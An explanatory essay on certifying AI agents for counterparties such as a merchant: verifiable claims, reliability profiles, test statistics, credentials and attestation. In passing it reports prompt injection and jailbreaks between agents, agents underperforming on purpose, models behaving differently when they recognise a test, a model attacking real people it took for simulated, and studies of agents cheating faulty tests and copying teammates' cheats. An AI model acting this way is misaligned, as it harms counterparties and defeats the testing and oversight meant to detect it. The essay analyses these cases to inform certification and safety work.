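# Third-party certification of AI agents: the proposal in "Infrastructure for AI Agents" and what it would take

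## What the proposal says and what problem it answers

Third-party certification is meant to give people and businesses reliable information about an AI agent before they deal with it. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in open-ended settings, such as comparing products and buying them online. A certifier that neither built nor runs the agent would check a claim about it and sign a statement of that claim, which anyone who encounters the agent could then check. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) proposes certification as one part of a wider research programme on the systems that agents will need around them.

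Suppose a merchant sells camera lenses through an agent that answers enquiries, negotiates prices and takes orders. An unknown buyer's agent asks for a discount on forty lenses. The merchant has to decide whether to go on, but the merchant's agent can see little beyond the messages it receives. It cannot tell what instructions the buyer gave, which tools the buyer's agent can use, whether a person will look at the order before payment, or whether the buyer's agent has any safeguard against leaking the prices they discuss.

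In this example, the merchant and its agent are the counterparties, those who deal with an agent and must decide whether to rely on it. The example is invented, but banks already face a version of it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that everyone who relies on a bank's agent, from customers to examiners, depends on "the judgment, competence, and self-description of the deploying institution".

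The merchant needs to know about one running copy of an agent. Chan and colleagues define an agent as a machine-learning model together with the parts that give it basic functions, such as memory and the software that steers the model. An agent instance is an agent running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and set of tools. They compare an instance to a process in an operating system, where one program can run several times at once. Two instances of the same product can serve different people and behave differently, so a merchant may have good reason to accept one and reject the other.

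### Changing the agent, or building around it

Much AI safety research focuses on the agent itself, for example by training a model to follow instructions, writing prompts for it, or filtering its training data. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions. They distinguish them from agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols that are outside agents and shape how agents interact with the world. In their comparison with road safety, driver training is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. They think the two kinds of work often complement each other.

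The merchant cannot rely on training alone. It cannot retrain the buyer's agent, which belongs to somebody else. It also cannot assume that the agent's developer trained it well, because nobody has found a reliable way to make agents resist people who try to subvert them. Chan and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason companies may want further assurance before they give agents valuable work.

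Unlike a red light, which applies to every driver, a certificate has an effect only if counterparties ask for it, recognise it and act on what they find. Chan and colleagues make much the same point about identifiers for agents, which are useful only where other parties can recognise them, whereas tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions help even if few people adopt them. Counterparties that do check certificates gain some leverage over agents they do not control, because an agent that fewer people will deal with can do less damage.

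Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by three functions. Attribution ties actions, properties and other information to particular agents, users or other actors. Interaction covers how agents deal with others, such as through channels that separate agent traffic from other traffic. Response means detecting and remedying harm, for example by collecting incident reports or reversing an agent's actions. Certification falls under attribution, along with identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person, and agent IDs, which identify an instance of an agent and can carry its certificates.

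### What a certificate would do

Chan and colleagues define certification infrastructure as the tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates. Someone makes a certificate by stating a claim about an agent's operation, behaviour or properties, such as which tools it can reach or how it handles sensitive information, and linking the claim to the agent so that counterparties can see it. Revoking a certificate means withdrawing it, for instance because the claim is out of date.

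"Infrastructure for AI Agents" divides verification into two parts, and the merchant needs both. Suppose the buyer's agent presents a certificate that it deletes confidential terms once a negotiation ends. The merchant must establish that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent now asking about lenses. The merchant learns nothing about how this agent treats confidential terms if a dishonest buyer has copied the certificate from an agent that does delete them, or if an honest buyer presents its own agent's certificate but nobody ever tested the claim.

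Under the definition, claims may come from a user, the deployer who runs the agent, or others such as outside auditors. Third-party certification is therefore one case of what Chan and colleagues propose, and they list who should make which claims as an open question.

The case for third-party certification starts with a problem that Chan and colleagues point out: when developers or users make claims about their own agents, counterparties may have no way to judge whether those claims are true. A buyer who means to cheat can tell a merchant "this agent keeps your terms confidential" as easily as one who means to honour it, so the claim does not help the merchant tell them apart. A digital signature would prove who made the claim, which matters if the merchant later wants to complain, but not that the claim is true. Honest owners can also be wrong, because evaluating AI systems is hard and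 experiments on them can mislead in subtle ways. An outside certifier deals with dishonesty if it has less to gain from a false answer. It reduces honest error only as far as it tests better than the owner did, since its own experiments can mislead too.

The merchant's case illustrates how a certificate could help establish trust before an interaction. Chan and colleagues say a certificate should contain only claims about things that people can feasibly know, given the state of the science. They expect demand for certificates to vary considerably with the stakes. A certificate that an agent forgets sensitive information, for example, matters more in a high-stakes negotiation than in a small purchase. They think demand could be high in government and in regulated fields such as health care, where software already has to meet quality standards.

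Certificates could also support recourse when something goes wrong. An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a message. Suppose the merchant's agent agrees to sell the forty lenses for almost nothing, and the merchant suspects that the buyer's messages contained such instructions. An auditor could investigate and certify that the agent was influenced by a prompt injection when it agreed. Chan and colleagues describe a contract in which two users let their agents trade on the understanding that the deal will be reversed if an independent third party, which could be an automatic monitoring system, finds that one agent jailbroke the other by getting it to abandon its safeguards.

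Unlike the certificate the merchant wanted at the start, this one requires the auditor to state what happened in a completed transaction, not to predict how an agent will behave. That should make the work easier, provided the auditor can read the record. But the record is a log of private dealings, and Chan and colleagues note that checking it for prompt injections raises privacy concerns that have no settled technical answer. Finding hidden instructions would also not show who planted them. The buyer may have done it, or the merchant's agent may have picked them up from an unrelated page, and a fair contract would presumably treat those cases differently.

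Merchants may resist reversal because they cannot plan around orders that might be undone, and users who can count on it have less reason to watch their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms, such as premiums and deductibles, as one way to keep users careful.

### Checking the work, or auditing the company

A counterparty can sometimes check an agent's output instead of relying on claims about the agent. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" gives the example of a software engineering agent. A customer may not know how reliable the agent is in general, but can run software to verify that its code is correct and reject the code if it fails. When such a check is easy to run and happens before anyone relies on the work, it is better evidence than a certificate because it tests the work the customer will use.

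The merchant can do some of this, such as waiting for the payment to clear before it ships the lenses. But much of what it wants to know never appears in anything the buyer's agent hands over. The merchant can't see whether the agent deletes the negotiated prices afterwards, and a cleared payment doesn't prove that the buyer authorised the agent to place an order of this size. So the case for certification is strongest where the product is hard to inspect or the harm comes from something other than the product.

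Another alternative is to audit companies. In Chan and colleagues' example, an auditor might verify that a cloud provider has a policy of running only agents that have passed certain safety standards. They treat such audits as a possible component of certification, but caution that the audits could be ineffective if many users modify and deploy their own agents.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for a management system through which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. Organisations can seek certification against it, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains. A company that meets the standard has policies and procedures in place and keeps reviewing them. ISO (2023) describes the approach as managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The merchant's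 question is about one specific application, the buyer's agent, which could have a badly written prompt and an unlimited payment card even if the buyer's employer held the certificate.

According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, requiring audits meant to confirm that AI companies comply with their own standards. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. It defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether it has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, which include publishing a framework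 for managing catastrophic risk. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2026) compares this work to the audits that large accounting firms already do of organisations against a stated control framework.

The Act is aimed at disasters. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It lists theft by an unsupervised model as relevant conduct, but only at that scale. The audit also covers only the developer. The Act's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or combine with other software, but the Act doesn't require those others to be audited. A buyer who takes an audited developer's model, rewrites its instructions and connects it to a payment account has built an agent that the auditor never examined.

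Changes of this kind are routine. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, and that teams at the payments company Stripe continuously create and modify their own agents on a service with more than a thousand skills and tools. They argue that a vendor's documents can establish what a product is capable of, but that what the agent can actually reach and do depends on how the institution configures it. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. Hsu and colleagues would accept a vendor assessment as useful evidence, as long as the final claim is about a particular deployment, meaning one configuration of model, software, tools and permissions under a named owner. An audit of the company could likewise be one input among several.

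### The comparison with website certificates

Chan and colleagues explain agent certificates by analogy with SSL certificates, the files that let a browser set up an encrypted connection to a website and confirm which domain it has reached. They also suggest that a certification system could warn counterparties away from agents without certain safeguards, just as browsers flag websites that lack the encrypted protocol HTTPS. The analogy is useful for understanding the mechanism, in which a trusted body signs a statement and software checks the signature instantly, but much less useful for judging how hard it will be to check that the statement is true.

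A certificate authority has little to establish about an ordinary website. For certificates issued to domain names only, it confirms that, on the date of issue, the applicant is the domain's registrant or controls it, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*. The Forum is the voluntary body in which authorities and browser makers agree their rules. An automated email challenge and a reply are enough, because the ability to answer is evidence of control.

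Certificate authorities do not check whether a site is honest. Josh Aas, who directed the organisation behind the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, wrote in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (2015) that a domain certificate ties a cryptographic key to a domain and carries no information about the site's reputation, safety or real-world owner. For an extended validation certificate, the authority also verifies the legal entity behind the site. Even so, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) limit these certificates to the holder's identity and expressly disclaim any assurance that the holder obeys the law, is honest in business or is safe to deal with.

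Fraudsters have easily obtained certificates on these terms. In the first three months of 2017, the security company Netcraft blocked phishing attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates. When Google announced in 2023 that it would remove the browser's lock icon, it said that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, and so displayed the icon, as quoted in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*. Search Engine Journal reports that only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research correctly understood what the lock meant.

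A phishing site can control its domain and have an entirely accurate certificate, so these figures do not show that the authorities checked badly. People read an accurate statement about a connection as evidence that the site's operator was honest. A merchant's agent might be less prone to this mistake than a person glancing at an icon, because its software could compare the exact wording of a claim with a rule. But somebody would still have to write the rule, and could make the same mistake.

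Certifiers have no equivalent of the email challenge for the properties that merchants care about most. An agent that is going to leak the prices can answer every question about confidentiality as well as one that is not. Other facts, such as which tools a given configuration permits, are more like domain control, and a certifier could check them against the configuration itself. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever violate a safety constraint, and they warn that certificates issued without meaningful guarantees could give a false sense of security. Another of Aas's objections to using certificates to police websites was that a site's content can change much faster than authorities issue and revoke certificates. An agent's memory, tools and instructions can likewise change between negotiations.

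## Stating a claim that can be tested, and testing it

Chan and colleagues suggest that a certificate could state, for example, which tools an agent can access, how capable it is after any modifications, how much autonomy its owner has authorised, and how it handles sensitive information. They leave open how to verify these claims. A certifier can read the agent's configuration, inspect logs of its past work, or observe its behaviour in tests. The configuration determines most of what the agent can access, but much less of how it will behave.

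Claims about an agent's tools are the easiest to check, but the certifier has to inspect the credentials because the owner's description of them may be wrong. Hsu and colleagues mention a policy that specifies read-only access while the credential in use also allows writing. They also warn that institutions with a lot of old software may struggle to list every tool an agent can use.

Checking a claim about an agent's authorised autonomy requires both its configuration and its logs. The configuration shows whether the software waits for a person's approval before it acts, and the logs give some idea of whether that person reads what they approve. Chan and colleagues say that agents under regular human oversight could be more trustworthy, but are not necessarily so.

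If the claim is that an agent deletes sensitive information after each negotiation, a certifier can confirm that the software has a deletion step and that the step ran each time. The information might still survive elsewhere, such as in a summary the agent wrote for its own later use. To check, the certifier could plant a distinctive false price in a trial negotiation, then search the agent's memory for it and try to get the agent to reveal it in later conversations. Finding the price would disprove the claim, but failing to find it is weaker evidence because the certifier may have looked in the wrong place.

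Capability after modification is the hardest of the four to test. Chan and colleagues suggest that weaker agents may be more vulnerable to prompt injection by stronger ones, so a user might want to deal only with agents no stronger than their own. The user would then need an upper limit on what the other agent can do, but a test shows only what it did during the test. An agent that fails a task may have lacked the right prompt or may be deliberately underperforming, and its owner has a reason to want it to look weak. Chan and colleagues expect accounting for modifications to involve analysing the agent's behaviour log, which raises the same privacy problem as checking a log for prompt injections.

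"Infrastructure for AI Agents" proposes that a certificate should claim only what people can feasibly know. This rule affects how claims are worded as well as which claims are chosen. A certifier could establish that the deletion step ran after the last 200 negotiations by a buyer's agent, and that 300 trial negotiations produced no leak, but not that the agent never leaks prices. A merchant who read the certificate as saying the agent never leaks prices would have the false sense of security that Chan and colleagues warn about.

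### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for such narrow claims, the Agent Reliability Profile, in a working draft for financial firms dated September 2026. Each Profile covers one deployment. It claims that the agent functions reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated operating domain, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. They write this scope as

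S(D) = (T, O, A<sup>+</sup>, A<sup>−</sup>, C)

where D is the deployment, T is its autonomy tier, O is its operating domain, A<sup>+</sup> and A<sup>−</sup> are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it.

The tiers run from T0, an agent that only reads or suggests, to T4, an agent that acts without real-time approval, within limits that software enforces. At T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. The operating domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Actions fall into twelve classes, graded mainly by how hard they are to undo. The draft lists fifty-five controls, such as spending caps and approval gates.

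Hsu and colleagues want each part to be falsifiable, and they describe what would make it fail. Applied to their example of a coding agent, the parts look like this:

| Part | What the Profile claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | T2: the agent plans coding work and opens pull requests (proposed changes to code); a person approves any merge or deployment | Logs show that the person approves by reflex |
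| Domain | Certain internal software services, with their repositories, tests and review process | The agent carries on after a task takes it outside those services |
| Actions | It may read code, run tests, draft code, and open or comment on pull requests. It may not merge, deploy, change access controls or the build pipeline, or read secrets | Its credentials allow a prohibited action |
| Controls | Human approval to merge, a repository token with minimal permissions, full logging | A control exists in the documents but not in the running system |

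A certifier can check the actions and controls rows largely by inspection, but has to test the domain row because it depends on the agent recognising out-of-bounds requests and stopping. The example also lists what the claim does not cover, including use on customer-facing systems. The claim expires after a month or on any material change.

The Profile also has floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. The coding agent must not attempt any catastrophic action during the tests, leave its tools in an unrecoverable state, or fall below a mandatory threshold for how often it detects the edge of its domain. An agent that tries even once to wipe a production database gets no Profile, however good its code is. The example gives no figure for the threshold, so a certifier would have to set one before testing that floor.

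### When the reviewer approves everything

Suppose the coding agent's software waits for an engineer's approval before every merge, and the engineer clicks "approve" within two seconds every time. Hsu and colleagues would classify this deployment as T3, even though it is nominally T2, because in practice the agent decides what to merge and the engineer gets involved only if something makes the agent ask for help. They cite automation research showing that people who supervise a competent system become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex.

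The evidence for T2 therefore includes how long approvals take and how often the reviewer edits or rejects a proposal. These figures are ambiguous on their own, since a careful engineer reviewing a very good agent would also reject few proposals. To help with this, Hsu and colleagues suggest that the system occasionally show the reviewer a proposal with a material error and block the action before it can do harm. A careful reviewer catches most of these errors, unlike an inattentive one. The draft leaves open how many errors a reviewer should have to catch, and whether such tests predict what reviewers do in unusual real cases.

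A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues think a well-built T4 system, with a tested way of stopping safely, may be safer than a T3 system that relies on a person who has stopped paying attention. The harm to a counterparty comes from a wrong label, because a merchant may accept a large order believing that somebody looked at it.

### How much evidence stands behind the claim

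The same Profile can rest on very different amounts of work. At Level 1, the institution compiles it from its own documents and settings and runs nothing. At Level 2, the institution tests its own agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests, so only Level 3 amounts to third-party certification. Hsu and colleagues let the levels differ between the four parts, and define the headline level as the lowest:

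L<sub>headline</sub> = min(L<sub>T</sub>, L<sub>O</sub>, L<sub>A</sub>, L<sub>C</sub>)

A deployment with Level 2 evidence for autonomy, Level 3 each for its domain and actions, and Level 1 for its controls has a headline level of 1. An average, 2.25, would hide that nobody had tested the controls. The four levels are also shown separately, so a counterparty that cares mostly about permitted actions can see that an outsider tested them.

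These levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the agent. An agent that moves money unsupervised can reach Level 3 while a harmless research tool is at Level 1. The assessor also cannot be fully independent when assessing autonomy, because distinguishing careful review from reflexive approval requires the approval logs of the real deployment, which the institution under assessment provides.

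Hsu and colleagues report no field results. They say the next step is empirical, starting with a test of whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. The Profile is a well-specified proposal for what to test, but nobody yet knows whether deployments with good Profiles have fewer incidents.

### What a clean set of tests can support

Suppose a certifier runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the agent fails at a rate *p*, and the tests are independent and representative of its real work, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

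Three hundred runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and at that rate a service that handles a million transactions a month could still have 100 failures a month.

The arithmetic also shows why Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can usefully bound the chance of an agent *ever* violating a safety constraint. To limit expected failures to one over the next *N* transactions, the certifier needs about 3*N* tests without a failure, so it would have to test the agent about three times as much as anyone will use it. For rare and serious failures, it is better to certify a software control that blocks the action than a long record without failures, provided the certifier can show that the agent cannot bypass the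 control.

Representative test runs are hard to get. Hsu and colleagues want test plans to include hostile inputs, broken tools, contradictory instructions and delayed handoffs to people. Such tests are a sensible way to find failures, but the mix is very different from ordinary use, so the share of them that an agent fails isn't its failure rate in use. A certifier would do better to report ordinary and hostile cases separately. Even then, the bound on the failure rate for hostile cases would be a poor guide to how often the agent fails against a fraudster, who can search for a message that works and then send it to everybody.

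### Agents that recognise a test

A test is also unrepresentative if the agent behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. An agent can have that suspicion without acting on it, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's own audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A certifier would need that estimate to judge how well its own results predict the agent's behaviour outside the test.

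*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides a little direct evidence, from an experiment it describes as very tentative. In an environment built to tempt it into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If the result holds up, a certifier whose tests are recognisable could measure something like the 7% rate while customers get something like the 34% rate. Running more tests would not help, because it would tighten the bound around the wrong rate.

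A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the cyber test it was taking, which was run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In simulated re-runs, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated. If evaluators didn't, an owner whose agent fails a floor could argue that the agent knew it was only a test.

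Testing an agent inside the deployer's own systems, as Hsu and colleagues propose for Levels 2 and 3, should leave fewer signs that the situation is artificial. Using logs of live work avoids the problem almost entirely, but exposes private dealings to the certifier. Hsu and colleagues still list as an open question how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when agents can tell they are being tested.

### Agents in company

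Certifiers will find it simplest to test an agent alone, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests that this can miss a lot. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

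When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents of the same model into teams with a shared file that showed the code teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat (34%) still cheated.

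A small change in the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. Agents working alone with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. This supports Hsu and colleagues' choice to attach claims to a particular deployment, since a certifier that tested the same model under slightly different instructions would have reported a very different rate of cheating.

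The agent's history also mattered. After seeing a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. A fresh agent that inherited only written notes cheated 39% of the time. A test of a newly started copy may therefore be a poor guide to how an instance that has been working with others all week will behave.

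The effect varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule above, 84 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3.6% on the failure rate. But Vaid usually reached 84 by running 14 problems six times each. If an agent's honesty depends mostly on the problem, the evidence is closer to 14 independent runs, and the agent could still fail on nearly one problem in five.

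Vaid's results show that an agent's good behaviour when it works alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a group. But all of the tasks were coding problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first example of cheating. The agents were also teammates, so the results don't show that a buyer's agent would copy bad behaviour from a stranger's agent in a negotiation. Vaid suggests that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. Hsu and colleagues would test a multi-agent system as a whole, which is possible when one institution runs all of it. A merchant's agent, however, deals with any agent that contacts it, and no certifier can test it with all of them.

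### Proving that one action was allowed

Another approach is to check each action as it arrives, rather than predict the agent's behavior. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic proof to an action, showing that the action satisfies an agreed policy. Someone first writes the policy as a formula in logic, and a compiler turns the formula into an algebraic expression that equals zero when the policy holds and is positive when it does not. The agent, or a program working for it, then produces a short proof that the expression equals zero. The recipient can check this proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation, and refuses the action if the check fails.

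The translation is simple at its core. An equation between two quantities becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the merchant requires that the payment equal forty times the agreed unit price, and that it come from account *a* or account *b*. Writing *m* for the payment, *u* for the unit price and *x* for the paying account, the condition becomes

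(*m* − 40*u*)² + (*x* − *a*)²(*x* − *b*)² = 0

At a unit price of $200, a payment of $8,000 from either account gives zero. A payment of $8,100 gives 10,000, and the merchant's software would refuse the order.

The proof avoids the problems with sampling. The merchant doesn't need 30,000 clean runs to believe it, and it is valid whether or not the agent suspects a test. Some versions of the cryptography can also keep part of the data secret, so a buyer could show that an order falls within a spending limit without revealing the limit. The policy would then have to require the limit to come from something the buyer's employer had signed, because otherwise the proof would show only that some large enough number exists.

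Gabbay says that such a proof does not show that the policy was a wise choice, that the compiler is free of bugs, or that the proof system's settings were properly governed. The proof also holds only under the assumptions of the underlying cryptography, with a small allowance for error. Work to turn the mathematics into a working scheme is still in progress, and Gabbay leaves some questions open, including how much computation each proof will require.

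The larger gap for the merchant is that a proof covers only the action it is attached to. A valid proof about one payment doesn't cover the next payment, or what the buyer's agent later does with the negotiated prices. The agent could attach a valid proof to every order and still pass the prices to a competitor through a channel that doesn't require proofs. To judge whether the agent will keep prices confidential, the merchant still needs evidence about the agent itself, which is subject to the limits of inspection and testing.

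## Attaching the certificate to a running agent, checking it and withdrawing it

Suppose a certifier has tested the buyer's agent and concluded, as far as tests can show, that it deletes negotiated prices. The merchant still has to establish that the agent now asking about forty lenses is the one the certifier tested.

The certifier writes the claim in a form that software can read and signs it with a private cryptographic key. The agent presents the signed certificate when it contacts the merchant. The merchant's software verifies the signature and checks that the merchant accepts this certifier, that the certificate belongs to the agent presenting it, and that the certifier has not withdrawn it. Finally, it applies the merchant's policy, which might let any certified agent buy one lens but require human approval for an order of forty.

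### Issuing and presenting a certificate

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a format for such statements called Verifiable Credentials. An issuer signs claims about a subject, a holder keeps the credential and presents it, and a verifier checks it. In the merchant's case, the certifier is the issuer, the buyer's agent is the holder and the merchant's agent is the verifier. The merchant's agent needs only the certifier's public key to check the signature, so it can do this without contacting the certifier.

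*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this format to agents in a working prototype. Whoever sets up an agent registers a lasting identifier for it on a blockchain, along with two public keys, each with a matching private key. The agent signs its messages with one private key. Its controller keeps the other, which is the only key that can change the identifier's record. Anyone who steals the agent's key can therefore impersonate the agent but cannot change the record.

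The sample credential in AgentDID gives an agent's overall score on AgentBench, a set of standard tasks, as 0.785 out of 1. This is the plain average of four scores that the credential also lists: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a web shop, 0.68 for working with an operating system and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The credential links to the full report. The overall score alone doesn't show the weak result on operating systems, and none of the scores would help a merchant worried about confidentiality.

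When two agents meet, the verifier sends the holder a random number that it has never used before. The holder signs a message containing this number and its credentials. The verifier then works through these checks:

1. It fetches the holder's public key from the blockchain and checks the signature on the message.
2. It looks for the random number in the message, which rules out a recording of an earlier exchange.
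3. It confirms that each credential comes from an issuer on its own list of trusted issuers, and that the issuer's signature is genuine.
4. It confirms that each credential names this holder as its subject.
5. It confirms that no credential has expired.

A buyer who copies another agent's certificate will fail these checks without that agent's private key. But the list doesn't include a check for revocation, so a verifier that followed it exactly would accept a withdrawn certificate until it expired.

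In experiments with up to 50 pairs of agents at once, the exchange took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. That is fast enough for the start of a negotiation over lenses, but too slow to repeat before every action if an agent acts every few seconds.

### Matching the running agent to the tested one

A certificate can still pass every check after an agent's owner has changed the agent. If the owner replaces the model a week after the test but keeps the same identifier and key, the signature is still genuine and the subject still matches. AgentDID has other credentials that cover an agent's underlying model and tools, but they also describe the agent as it was on the day of issue.

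A valid signature shows who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. Li and Xia (2026) point out in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* that it does not show the claim is complete either. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) find the same limit in all the authentication methods they survey in *AI Identity*. These methods verify a token or certificate, but not the model, its instructions or what it is about to do.

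Fraudsters can exploit this limit without forging anything. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an agent publishes an Agent Card that advertises its skills. The publisher can sign the card, but no third party checks the contents. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could use its card to win most available tasks under its own valid identity.

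AgentDID's issuer tests which model an agent uses by sending it a fresh prompt and checking the reply for a watermark. This is a hidden pattern that the model's developer builds into its text and that anyone can detect with public information. A counterparty could repeat the test before a deal. But a dishonest owner could pass the test prompt to the certified model and negotiate with a different one, and a watermark gives no information about the agent's instructions.

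The verifier in AgentDID also checks the agent's current state. It asks the agent to summarise a passage, look up the date and compute a hash of the passage, using named tools within a time limit. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. The two agents can also hash their records of the conversation and compare the results. These checks can reveal that an agent has lost a tool or forgotten the conversation, but an agent with new instructions to send the prices to a competitor could still pass both.

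A certifier could narrow the gap by hashing the configuration it tested and putting the hash in the certificate. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that includes hashes of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document, so that a change to either invalidates the identity. A certifier could also hash the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. But the merchant can't compute the hash of an agent on somebody else's computer, and a dishonest buyer could report the expected value. Correcting a typo in the instructions would also change the hash as much as rewriting them. And an owner who rents a model without access to its parameters has to rely on the provider to report which version is running.

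In host attestation, the computer running the agent reports on it. SPIRE, a system for giving identities to software, has a small program on each machine that inspects a process before issuing it a credential. The program can check, for example, which account started the process and the hash of the software package it started from. This stops a rogue process from getting another's credential, but the merchant has to trust whoever administers the machine, and that may be the buyer. The check can also miss changes outside the package. If the agent loads its instructions from a database, somebody can rewrite them without changing the package's hash.

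Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the administrator. A suitable processor measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built in. The merchant then has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's resistance to tampering, and the certifier's judgment about what the measurement should cover. A measurement at start-up also misses everything the agent reads later, which can change how it behaves. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

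On a trustworthy host, these techniques can confirm that an agent still has no tool for sending payments, but not that it keeps secrets.

### Who answers for the agent

Even if the merchant knew that the certificate matched the agent, it would not know from that alone whom to pursue if the prices leaked. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding for this purpose. Someone verifies a legal identity, such as a company's, and the agent's ID carries a link to that identity alongside the agent's certificates. The ID of the buyer's agent might therefore link to a certificate about deleting prices and to a record that a particular camera shop is accountable for the agent.

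Chan and colleagues stress that an agent can be bound to an identity without that identity becoming public. A trusted intermediary could hold the shop's name and release it when the merchant needs it for legal action, much as internet providers share users' details in criminal investigations. An agent could also show that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. It may need to be bound to more than one party, because an employee, the manager who reviews the agent's work and an insurer could each bear part of the responsibility.

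An agent ID can also connect activity across services. Unlike a login token for one shop, it could show that the same agent defrauded another shop, or that it created several smaller agents to divide up the work. But it would also make the agent and its user easier to track. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers who obtained logs of this activity could pick out valuable targets, or plant hidden instructions on websites that an agent often visits. Attackers might also steal the IDs. With less anonymity, users could be harassed, and potential whistleblowers may decide to stay silent.

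Zero-knowledge proofs offer some protection by letting an agent prove that it holds a valid certificate without revealing the rest of the certificate's contents. Otsuka and colleagues note that they can also stop verifiers from linking one presentation to the next. However, this would keep two defrauded merchants from discovering that they had dealt with the same agent. An intermediary could record which presentations came from the same agent and reveal this only after a complaint, but its records would be an attractive target.

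### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity, but its project starts with agents inside an organisation, and the buyer's agent is external. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks how a company might identify its agents and what information about them is essential. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project does not yet aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may.

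The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has since begun a series of blog posts, starting in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026). According to Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, that post's closing advice is to check existing access systems against current standards, because agents will quickly make their weaknesses worse. An October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), covers principles for designing identity systems. These posts offer guidance but do not set a standard for agent certificates.

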